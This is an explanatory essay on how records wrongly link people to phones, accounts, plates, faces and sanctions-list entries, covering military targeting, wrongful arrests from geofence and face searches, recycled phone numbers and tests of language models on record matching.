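A second system, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An alert is right only if the army has linked the phone to the right man and the man to the right house, and even a correct alert can be out of date within hours. One of Abraham's sources described bombing houses when the wanted man was not there.

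The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The army gave no alternative to the 10 percent error rate, which, like the account of 20-second checks, still depends on the word of anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch argued in a September 2024 analysis of the army's digital tools that phone tracking is too imprecise to establish where a particular person is, and that relying on it could break the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. This criticism would apply even if analysts reviewed every target, as long as they relied on the phone's location.

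### One Google account on two phones

An online account can be signed in on several devices in different places at once. Police in Avondale, Arizona, overlooked this when they investigated the murder of Joseph Knight, who was shot from a white Honda just after midnight on 14 March 2018.

After a week without a suspect, the police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which requires a company to list the devices that were in a given area at a given time. 12 News' *Avondale police arrested wrong man in 2018 murder using Google data* reports that Google returned four accounts, one of which belonged to Jorge Molina, a 23-year-old warehouse worker. Molina owned a white Honda, and somebody using his account had searched for "shooting in Avondale" that night. In December, the police arrested him and told him they knew "one hundred percent" that his phone had been at the scene.

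Molina had spent the evening with friends. According to Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*, text messages and Uber receipts showed that he said goodbye to one of them at his home at about 12:11 a.m. A camera recorded the murder two miles away at 12:12. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job, but prosecutors never charged him.

Molina's lawsuit alleges that his mother's former partner had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still signed in to Molina's account. The same man often drove the Honda, and the police had known since October that officers had once caught him driving it without a licence. Molina's public defender gave a slightly different explanation, that Molina had sometimes signed in on other people's phones. 12 News noted that nobody knew for certain whether this had happened on the night of the murder.

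In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*, an officer said the location data, search history and other information had together given police probable cause to arrest Molina. He declined to say whether Molina was the wrong man. The police later said they had probable cause to arrest the former partner, according to ABC15's *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest*.

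The account and the car may not have been independent evidence against Molina, because the same relative could have been using both. If somebody else uses each 10 percent of the time, and the two uses are unrelated, somebody else has both only 1 percent of the time. But if one relative usually uses them together, the figure is close to 10 percent. The internet search added no evidence about who held the phone, because it came from the same account.

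The lawsuit also says the police had a warning sign in their own files. On another date, Google's data placed Molina at a retirement community in Scottsdale while his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town, so someone else must have had the card, the device Google was tracking, or both.

### Internet addresses that lead to the wrong door

An internet provider gives a customer's connection an IP address, a number that websites receive when the customer visits. The provider may later give the same address to another customer, so to trace somebody who uploaded an illegal image, the police need both the address and the exact time of the upload. They ask the provider which customer had it then.

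If an investigator gets the time of an upload wrong, the internet provider may name the wrong customer. Suppose a Californian company reports an upload at 11:30 p.m. Pacific time on 3 January, which is 7:30 a.m. on 4 January in Britain. If a British officer reads the reported time as British time, the officer will ask who had the IP address eight hours before the upload, and the provider will correctly name that customer.

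The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance by British public bodies, has investigated such mistakes for years. Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a case in which a police specialist was looking for the source of indecent images of children. When requesting the details of the customer behind an IP address, the specialist selected 2019 instead of 2018. The provider gave the details of the customer who had the address a year later, and officers arrested an innocent person. In another case, an authority mistook the customer's billing address for the place where somebody had used the connection, and sent officers there.

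The table gives totals for all requests for communications data (who used a phone or internet connection, when and where, but not what they said). The figures come from IPCO's annual reports and, for the 2020 investigations, from Jacques (2022), *Report published on use of covert powers*.

| Year | Errors in which an authority obtained data | Investigations of potentially serious errors | Result |
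|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2020 | 1,005 | 29 | 4 caused significant harm |
| 2023 | 1,551 | 11 | 2 passed the threshold for telling the people affected, including 1 wrongful arrest |
| 2024 | 1,730 | 9 | None passed it |

The 2023 investigations cover all of IPCO's work, and one of the two serious cases concerned phones that officials had seized from migrants. All four harmful cases in 2020 involved working out which customer had an IP address at a given time.

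IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* puts the 1,730 errors at 0.5 percent of that year's 345,567 authorisations. In 726 of them, somebody had used the wrong phone number or other identifier, and in 470 the wrong time or date. Most were slips, such as swapping two digits, and staff usually noticed the errors before they caused harm. In the nine cases that IPCO investigated, police trying to reach someone in danger went to the wrong address, and while they were there they were not helping that person. IPCO didn't consider these errors serious enough to write to anyone affected.

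The real rate of wrong-person errors from IP addresses could be higher or lower than 0.5 percent. Many of the authorisations concern phones, and many of the errors have nothing to do with identity. Authorities also report most of the errors themselves, so the count leaves out any that nobody noticed. It probably also leaves out lookups that correctly name the customer when the person online was a lodger or visitor.

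IPCO still considers linking an IP address to a home or a person the biggest risk of a serious error. Since 2017, British authorities have had a strategy of asking colleagues to check one another's lookups. IPCO believes these checks, done carefully, can greatly reduce or even eliminate serious errors. The fall in investigations from 29 to 9 is consistent with this, but other changes in police work could also explain it. A colleague checking a request can notice a wrong year but can't tell from it that a lodger was using the connection.

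### Number plates

Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars, convert the plate to text and compare it with a list of wanted vehicles. Very few passing cars are wanted, so even a good reader can produce many false alerts. Suppose cameras read a million plates a day, of which 50 belong to wanted cars. If the software misreads 1 percent of plates, and one misreading in a thousand matches a wanted plate, the system will produce 10 false alerts a day and about 50 true ones.

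An officer can catch almost all plate misreads by looking at the photograph, which still shows the real plate, but that doesn't always happen. In Sherwood, Arkansas, an officer stopped a family at gunpoint on 11 February 2026 after a camera misread their plate, and police handcuffed both parents before anyone noticed the mistake, according to Carscoops. CBS News described a case in Española, New Mexico, where a lawsuit says a camera read a "2" as a "7" and police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose sister was driving. CBS News found that such stops often result from both machine and human errors.

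In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a motoring journalist who was testing a Range Rover. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reported that a plate reader had wrongly flagged the car as stolen. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns against the cameras, says officers had tracked him for days. It lists a similar stop of a journalist testing a Range Rover in Nebraska the same month.

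Checking the photograph won't catch a mistake in the list of wanted vehicles. In April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice, Colorado officers put a driver's plate on such a list by mistake, and police repeatedly pulled him over. In August, Wisconsin police stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in a week because of an alert that wrongly linked her car to a murder. Milwaukee police said a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. An expiry date on the alert might have prevented the second stop, as might a rule that the first officers to discover a mistake must get the alert cancelled before they leave.

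A camera can also record a similar car instead of the right one. San Diego police were looking for an Alfa Romeo after somebody brandished a gun, and a plate reader seemed to confirm that they were right to suspect two men in one. The men's lawyer told the Times of San Diego that the camera had recorded a different Alfa Romeo and that one of the men, Parra, had been five miles from the crime. Parra spent nearly a month in jail after a witness identified him at the roadside. The witness was a separate source from the camera, but that doesn't make the identification reliable.

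These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) contains more than 200 incidents, but some involve officers using the cameras to stalk romantic partners rather than wrongful stops. The database also doesn't count correct alerts. It shows that wrongful stops happen in many places, but not how often alerts lead to them.

### Recycled phone numbers

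Phone companies reuse cancelled numbers because the supply is limited. US rules require a company to wait at least 45 days before giving a number to someone else. The new customer may receive the previous owner's medical reminders or login codes, and could use the codes to get into that person's accounts.

Lee and Narayanan studied the risk from recycled phone numbers in 2020, using numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to their prepaid customers. To find recycled numbers, they looked for blocks in which no two available numbers were within 10 of each other, since numbers that have never been assigned tend to come in long runs. They then searched for signs of a previous owner on two people-search sites and six large websites, including Google, Facebook and PayPal.

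| Result | T-Mobile (100 numbers) | Verizon (159 numbers) | Total (259 numbers) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any sign of a previous owner | 94 | 121 | 215 (83%) |
| Personal details on a people-search site | 75 | 96 | 171 (66%) |
| An account at one of the six websites | 79 | 92 | 171 (66%) |
| Such an account, and an email address in a password leak | 50 | 50 | 100 (39%) |

A stranger can't always take over a linked account. Lee and Narayanan stopped as soon as a website confirmed that an account existed, so for most accounts they could not tell whether a text message would be enough to reset the password. They also drew their sample from blocks of numbers that looked recycled, so the percentages don't apply to every number a new customer might get. They estimated that Verizon had about a million recycled numbers available at any time, with a plausible range of 420,000 to 1.6 million.

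In a second test, Lee and Narayanan obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored each for a week. They recorded who called or texted but did not read the messages. Nineteen of the numbers (9.5 percent) received sensitive communications meant for a previous owner. Six received login codes, and 14 received calls or texts from senders such as pharmacies, schools and banks. The true share for these numbers is probably higher, because a week is short and the researchers counted only senders they could identify. But they chose only numbers with a linked online account, so the share for all recycled numbers could be lower.

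Customers had little chance of learning how long their carrier kept a cancelled number before reusing it. Lee and Narayanan called T-Mobile and Verizon 13 times each to ask. The answers ranged from one hour to one year at T-Mobile and from one week to four months at Verizon.

T-Mobile and Verizon responded in December 2020 by publishing the 45-day minimum and reminding customers to update their accounts before giving up a number. T-Mobile also changed the instructions for its call-centre staff. Verizon had already changed its prepaid system in November so that users could no longer list every available number. According to Gizmodo, Narayanan said in 2021 that the companies had improved their documentation but had not made the attack harder.

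There has been more progress in helping organisations find out when a number has changed hands. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, opened a database of reassigned numbers in November 2021. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Provides Additional Guidance for Users* (2024) explains that every phone company must report its permanent disconnections each month. A disconnected number must stay out of use for 45 days, so the report should normally arrive before the number goes to a new customer.

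A caller enters a number and a date into the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database, which returns "yes" if the number was disconnected on or after that date (FCC, 2021). Suppose a clinic last confirmed a patient's number on 1 March 2024, and the patient gave it up on 10 June 2025. If the clinic enters 1 March 2024, it gets a "yes" and knows not to text the results. If it has no record of when it confirmed the number and enters today's date, it gets a "no", even though a stranger may now have the number.

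The FCC built the database to reduce unwanted calls, not to protect accounts. Lee (2021) noted in his slides on the study, *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, that users must apply for access and pay a significant fee per query. He suggested giving websites special access if they rely on phone numbers for logins.

Phone companies are now developing a similar service. *Number Recycling*, from CAMARA, an open-source project for phone networks, describes a standard way for an app to check whether a number's subscriber has changed since a given date, for instance before texting a login code. CAMARA released a second version in September 2025 but still lists the standard as in progress. Vodafone's *Number Recycling (CAMARA)* offers the check in Britain. The check can detect that a company gave a number to a new customer, but it would miss a phone that a man lent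 to his brother, or the SIM cards in the Taliban's bag, because the registered subscriber stays the same.

### Checking who has the phone now

An organisation that links a person to a phone, account, address or vehicle should record the date somebody last confirmed the link. It needs that date to make useful queries to the FCC's database and to judge when a link is too old to trust. If 5 percent of phone numbers change hands each year, a link to a number has about a 1 percent chance of being out of date ten weeks after it was confirmed. An IP address can change hands much sooner, so the police need the exact time and time zone of its use.

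Confirming a link requires recent evidence about the person. If a bank texts a code to a number and receives the right reply, it knows only that somebody has the phone, and a new owner of the number would pass the same test. The bank would learn more by asking a question that only its customer can answer or by checking an identity document at a branch. A photograph or video of the person holding the phone can also help, although recognising a face can also go wrong.

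Before doing anything that could seriously harm somebody, the organisation also needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first. If a phone link is wrong 19 percent of the time, as in the three-year example, and a second source is wrong 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong together only about 1 percent of the time. But if the second source is a camera pointed at the phone's location, the risk may stay close to 19 percent. The organisation can test whether a second source is independent by asking what it would have shown if someone else had been carrying the phone. In the Takhar case, the drone video could have looked the same, but a neighbour could have described a different man.

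Investigators should give evidence against the link at least as much attention as evidence for it. If an account and a bank card are used in different places at the same time, or a man on a tracked phone gives an unexpected name, they should find out why before they act. In Molina's case, this would have meant asking who else used his account and his car, which the police had nine months to do.

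## Using faces and fingerprints to confirm identity

People can't lend someone else their face or fingerprints as they can a phone. Biometric matching, which compares such physical features, can show that the person at the counter is the person in a stored photograph. But the computer still compares two tokens, a template made from the new image and one made from the stored image. The comparison can't show whether whoever filed the stored image attached the right name to it.

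A biometric check can catch a wrong-person error only if the stored sample came from the intended person. In the invented case of the roofer and the schoolteacher, a face check would protect the man who bought the roofer's car, because he doesn't look like the photograph in the roofer's record. But the clerk attached the teacher's record to the warrant by mistake, so the teacher's face and fingerprints would match that record and make the officer more confident of having the right man. If the court also held fingerprints from the roofer's original arrest, comparing the teacher's with those would clear him.

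### Checking one record or searching millions

A *one-to-one* check compares a person with a single record, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. A *one-to-many* search compares one image with every image in a database, for example to identify someone filmed by a security camera. The same software can do both, but each extra record in a search adds another chance of a false match.

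If *f* is the chance that images of two different people match, a search of *N* images produces an average of *N* × *f* false matches. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The table uses two illustrative values of *f*.

| Images compared | False matches if *f* is 1 in 1 million | False matches if *f* is 1 in 600 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million checks | 1 in 600 million checks |
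| 4,000 | 1 in 250 searches | 1 in 150,000 searches |
| 38.5 million | about 39 per search | 1 in 16 searches |
| 1 billion | 1,000 per search | about 2 per search |

FACES, a face-search system run by a Florida sheriff's office, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a wrongful-arrest lawsuit. Clearview AI sells searches of billions of photographs copied from the internet, according to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

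The first row is too optimistic if the impostor isn't a random stranger. A thief with ten stolen passports will use the one whose photograph looks most like him. Fingerprints are less vulnerable to this, since even identical twins have different ones. But searching a larger database raises the chance of a false match for fingerprints too, and a smudged partial print from a crime scene contains much less detail than a print taken at a police station.

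The false-match rate, *f*, also differs between groups of people. According to IT Brief Australia, NIST, the US standards institute, has found in tests that face-matching algorithms can produce more false matches for women, younger people and people with darker skin. Suppose a tenth of the people passing a camera belong to a group whose false-match rate is ten times everyone else's. That group would receive 53 percent of the false matches. Police in Western Australia, who have used face matching on the street, say testing shows minimal variation between groups in controlled conditions. Both statements can be true, because algorithms differ and because a strict threshold can make false matches rare in every group even if they remain more common in some.

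### Why a search can return somebody when the right person is missing

A camera checking passers-by against a watchlist normally raises an alert only if a similarity score exceeds a threshold. An investigator's search often returns the most similar faces in the database instead, ranked by score. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone in the results is innocent. A bigger database makes this error harder to notice, because the best lookalike among 38 million faces will resemble the culprit much more closely than the best among a thousand.

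The score measures how similar two templates are, but police sometimes describe it as a "93% match", which sounds like a 93 percent chance of having the right person. Suppose one stranger in 10 million would score 93 or more against a particular image. A database of 38.5 million people would then contain about four such lookalikes. If the culprit had an even chance of being in the database and was certain to score that high, only about one in nine of the people with such scores would be the culprit. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida nevertheless called the score "a probability rating" of similarity in a statement to Action News Jax (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, 2026).

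Poor images make the scores less reliable. People in driving-licence photographs and mugshots face the camera in good light, whereas a security camera may catch a face from above, in shadow or partly covered. A blurred image also loses some of the detail that distinguishes the culprit from his lookalikes.

### A police trial with published counts

From 22 June to 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia mounted cameras on or near marked vehicles and compared passing faces with a list of people they were looking for. The list had around 4,000 people on it, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. While the police commissioner was briefing reporters about the trial, the system picked out a woman in the crowd who was wanted for failing to appear in court.

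The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of 100 deployments at 43 locations:

| Result | Count |
|---|---:|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 |
| Arrests | 122 |
| Registered sex offenders identified | 146 |

The police give the false positive rate as 0.00065 percent, or about 1 in 153,000 faces. The false discovery rate, meaning the share of alerts that were wrong, was 3 percent. In airline screening, by contrast, about 40 percent of the possible matches that reached the screening center were wrong.

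If the police compared every face with all 4,000 people, the software made about 5.5 billion comparisons, with roughly one false match per 610 million. That rate is close to those in the better column of the table above. At the same rate, one in 16 searches of a database the size of Florida's would still produce a false match.

With ten times as many people on the watchlist, the police could also expect about 90 false alerts instead of 9. If the extra people were as likely to walk past the cameras as the original 4,000, correct alerts would also rise tenfold, and the share of wrong alerts would stay at 3 percent. But if the extra people lived in other states and never came near the cameras, correct alerts would not increase, and about 24 percent of all alerts would be wrong.

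British trials support the same conclusion. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports that the force made 383,356 match attempts and got 61 alerts, one of which was wrong. The watchlists for those deployments held 1,322 people in total. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a smaller immigration trial at the port of Holyhead, with about 7,500 faces and no incorrect alerts. That trial was too small to prove much, because a system that wrongly flagged one face in 5,000 would still have had a 22 percent chance of making no mistakes.

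The Australian figures leave out people on the list whom the cameras failed to recognise. The police could estimate that number by adding volunteers' photographs to the list and having the volunteers walk past the cameras. Nine errors are also too few for a useful comparison between groups. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argues in its critique *WA police facial recognition* that error rates in police use remain uncertain because there is little audited data from live trials. The counts in this trial come from the police, who are now carrying out an internal evaluation.

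Still, the trial had some advantages over a search for an unknown suspect. The police used their own photographs of people they were already looking for, and they set the threshold to keep wrong alerts rare. Under police policy, an alert alone did not justify an arrest. An officer could speak to the person on the spot, so a mistake might delay someone for a few minutes. In the American cases that follow, the person was hundreds of miles away, and nobody corrected the mistake until after an arrest.

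### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In spring 2025, somebody used false documents to commit bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police investigating a similar case in West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

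West Fargo police passed the result to detectives in Fargo, who wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched with the surveillance photographs. The detectives also assumed that the suspect in their own case had used the same ID, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. A judge issued a warrant on 1 July, and Lipps was under arrest by 14 July. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo. Part of her time in jail in Tennessee may have been for an unrelated probation violation.

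A Fargo detective first interviewed Lipps on 19 December, according to the police timeline reproduced in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). By then her lawyer had found bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. Lipps says that she had never been to North Dakota before her arrest, and that she lost her home and car because of the arrest.

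In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained the mistake by pointing out that a person who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person in its photograph. It is unclear whether the photograph was of Lipps or of someone who resembled her. If it was of Lipps, the software found the right face, and the error was to assume that she had carried the ID into the bank. According to her lawsuit, she and the woman on the surveillance video differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

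Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### The error that a perfect matcher would leave

Even software that never confused two faces could lead police to the wrong person if the name on the matching record were wrong. Suppose a man gives his brother's name when police arrest him for theft, and an officer files his photograph under that name. Two years later, a camera records him committing a robbery. The software correctly matches the footage to his old photograph, but the photograph is filed with his brother's name and address, so police go to the brother's house.

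Comparing the brother's face with the image from the robbery could prevent this arrest. Checking his name, address and date of birth would not reveal the mistake, because the record contains his details. If the brothers are identical twins, the police would need fingerprints or evidence of where each man was.

A conviction can also end up on the wrong person's record. If an officer adds a thief's conviction to his brother's file, a later face check of the brother will confirm that the file is his. An employer who asks for a background check will then see a conviction that isn't the brother's, even though the face match is correct. Comparing the brother's fingerprints with those taken at the thief's arrest would expose the mistake.

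### Two arrests from Jacksonville searches

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested, accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He is suing over the arrest, and the following account comes from his complaint.

In November 2023, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. The suspect's face was in partial shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these images and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". When the investigating officer phoned him, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect.

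The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. She had earlier described the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives 300 miles away. Police also checked number-plate readers and found no record of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This was weak evidence, because he could have travelled another way, but it was consistent with his denial. The officer left the call, the plate search and the description of a regular customer out of his warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

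Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, spent more than 50 days in jail over the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville in April 2025. A deputy had run surveillance video and a fake Georgia ID through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson with a score of 85 percent, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. The buyer and the buyer's brother each picked him out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

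In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported that the same sheriff's office had also wrongfully arrested a 38-year-old man.

### Did police treat the result as a lead?

Police departments defend face search as a source of leads. It can suggest a name when no witness knows the suspect, and a wrong suggestion does little harm if detectives check it before they act. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls the results "strictly investigative leads". The sheriff's office that runs FACES says users must investigate independently before deciding that a person in the results committed a crime.

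West Fargo's police appear to have followed this principle. They had the same Clearview result as Fargo's police, decided they did not have enough evidence, and charged nobody. In Fargo, Zibolski said detectives had taken further steps "independent of AI", but Sottile found it unclear what other evidence linked Lipps to the crimes. Lipps's lawyers said they had seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Zibolski also pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case. Such a review adds little protection if the reviewers rely on the same mistaken assumption about the photograph as the police.

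The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has a better argument in Richardson's case. It denies that face recognition decided the arrest, and notes that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the suspect. Two identifications by people who had such a good look would normally be strong evidence, but the software had chosen Richardson because he resembled the man they met.

A witness's identification can add little evidence when the candidate closely resembles the culprit. The candidate in the earlier example has about an 11 percent chance of being the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a set of photographs 70 percent of the time, and a close lookalike 50 percent of the time. If the witness picks the candidate, his chance of being the culprit rises only to 15 percent, and a second witness who picks him raises it to 20. If witnesses would pick an innocent candidate only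 10 percent of the time, a single identification would raise the chance to 48 percent. The problem is worse if police choose the other photographs to resemble the candidate, because he may then be the only one who closely resembles the culprit.

Having an officer compare the two faces has the same weakness, and people are not especially good at comparing faces. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional face examiners have an average error rate of about 30 percent in simulated search tasks. Officers may also trust a high score more than their own eyes, a tendency known as automation bias.

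Bank records and work timesheets are more useful because they don't depend on what anybody looks like. In both Lipps's and Richardson's cases, the defence produced these records after the arrest. In Dillon's case, the police looked for independent evidence by running a plate search, but left the result out of the warrant application.

These cases can't show how often police skip such checks, because leads that detectives correctly discard rarely become news. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face searches. More than half of those arrests involved a witness picking the wrong person from a set of photographs. Nobody has published the total number of searches, so the rate of wrongful arrests can't be calculated. The count is also probably too low, since one woman's arrest in June 2021 did not become public until April 2026.

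Some places have responded by banning police face search. Detroit and Indiana allow it but forbid an arrest based only on a search result and a photo lineup. If Dillon's complaint is accurate, that rule would probably have prevented his arrest unless the officer had found other evidence connecting him to Jacksonville Beach.

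## Language models that match records, answer questions about people and act for them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can compare two records in different formats, write a paragraph about a person, or use other software to change that person's booking. It usually starts from a name. A bank analyst may check a match the model suggests, but a reader may believe the paragraph without checking it, and the model may change the booking before anyone reviews it.

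### Screening companies against sanctions lists

Banks must not deal with people and companies under sanctions, so they compare customers and payments with official lists, including the Treasury list in the TransUnion case. Many use *fuzzy matching*, which measures how similar two strings of letters are without considering their meaning. It may rate "Havin Bank Limited" about as similar to "Havin Bank Ltd", the same bank, as to "Haven Banking Co.", a different one.

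Allen and Hatfield (2025), two staff members at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models do better in a paper titled *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists. They paired each with an identical copy, a harmless variation, a similar name or address belonging to somebody else, and an unrelated one, which made 2,756 pairs. Another language model, GPT-4o, helped write the close variations. Four larger and four smaller models then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

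Allen and Hatfield compared the models with the best fuzzy method they tried, after standardising abbreviations such as "Ltd". On average, over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models made 92 percent fewer false matches and found 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models made 80 percent fewer false matches and found the same number of true ones. The effect on missed matches depends on how many true matches the fuzzy software already finds. If a bank's software finds 85 of 100, a model that finds 11 percent more would find about 94, cutting the misses from 15 to about 6.

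The language models were far slower than the fuzzy methods. The larger models took three minutes on average to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took seven thousandths of a second. A larger model would need more than 12 hours to compare one customer with 100,000 records, one after another. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that accepts identical strings, rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the larger models' running time by 45 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest model halved it again. They did not estimate how much staff time the bank would save by reviewing fewer false alerts, which could matter more than the computing time.

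Half of the test pairs in the study were true matches, but true matches are very rare among a bank's customers. If fuzzy-matching software produces 1,000 false alerts for every 9 true ones, the improvements in the study would change that to 80 false alerts and 10 true ones. Analysts would have much less work, but 89 percent of the alerts would still be false.

The study also provides little evidence about namesakes. It excluded personal names because the lists contain so many different spellings of foreign names, and it counted every identical pair as a true match. In the TransUnion case, different people had identical names, so a language model given only those names would be unable to tell the people apart.

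### Records of people

OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists from many countries, employs analysts to decide whether two entries refer to the same person or company. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turned 755,540 of these decisions into a public test. In about 38 percent of the pairs, both entries are for people. One pair is two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of banned persons. They have different fathers, cities and national identity numbers, but OpenSanctions' rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

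The next table shows error rates calculated from the published counts for the whole test, which also covers companies, ships and other records.

| Program | Different subjects wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 62% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 7.9% |

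The rates of wrong matches are high because the test contains only pairs that an earlier step had picked out as similar. OpenSanctions also sets its own program's match threshold very low, since analysts review the results. The missed-match rates are probably lower than they should be, because a third of the pairs are matches that OpenSanctions' software added automatically, for instance between two records of the same person's job after an analyst had merged the entries for that person.

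The language models mostly made the opposite mistake from the rules, failing to match records that belonged to the same person. They sometimes treated birth dates one day apart as proof of two different people, and they failed to recognize the same name written in two scripts. Smith and colleagues had told the models to look for conflicts between the records, which may have encouraged the mistake with birth dates. That mistake resembles the problem with vetoes, where one typing error can rule out a true match.

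Language models can also use details that don't fit into a standard field. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares this with friends who, when asked which Stephen they mean, mention his school or an old girlfriend, not his tax number. This works only if both records contain such details, and a watchlist entry may hold little more than a name. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) took another approach in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*. They trained a model to split Indian names into their parts before training it to decide whether two names belong to the same customer.

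Language models add little to the matching of ordinary records that hold only a name and a year of birth. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, searched a million records from a later voter file for North Carolina voters who had moved house. In one version of the test, he removed the right record for one voter in five, so any link for those voters was a false match.

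| Program | Uses a language model | True matches found | Absent voters linked to somebody else |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| fuzzylink | Yes | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| EnsembleLink | Yes | 94.4% | 6.5% |
| fastLink | No | 92.2% | 1.8% |
| Splink | No | 93.4% | 8.8% |

The two programs with language models found slightly more of the voters, but one of them made more false matches than fastLink, which uses the classical scoring method. Fuzzylink's error rate may be low partly because it had GPT-5.2 label some of the pairs used in the test. Dasanaike, who developed EnsembleLink, also tested the programs on voter records altered in controlled ways. The classical programs did four to six points better with nicknames, but only EnsembleLink could handle first and last names in the wrong fields.

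The difference is much larger when a name appears in two scripts. For names of people, organisations and places in six languages, EnsembleLink found 66 percent of the English equivalents and fastLink found 4 percent. But when the right name was missing from the list, EnsembleLink still linked 34 percent of searches to a wrong name. A bank that adopts such a program to catch Arabic or Russian spellings would need to check another identifier before acting on a match.

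### Using the model's confidence as a threshold

A match score is *calibrated* if, for example, 90 percent of the pairs that score 90 percent are true matches. In the voter test, the classical scores were well calibrated. The average gap between the score and the actual share of true matches was 1 percentage point for Splink and 2 for fastLink, compared with 7 for fuzzylink. With names in different scripts, fuzzylink's gap was 25 points, because its matches were right much more often than its scores indicated. After Dasanaike adjusted the scores using a small sample of pairs with known answers, every gap was 1 point or less.

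A small average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can hide large gaps at some confidence levels. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to match products, songs, citations and companies. The average gap was between 0.4 and 5.5 points, but in the test of products from two shops, the gap in the worst band of scores was 93 points. Few pairs fell into such bands, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

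Allen and Hatfield also found that scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly changed their results. This makes the threshold easy to choose, but a bank can't avoid many false matches by raising it, even if it is willing to miss more true ones. A wrong match that scores 99 would pass any practical threshold.

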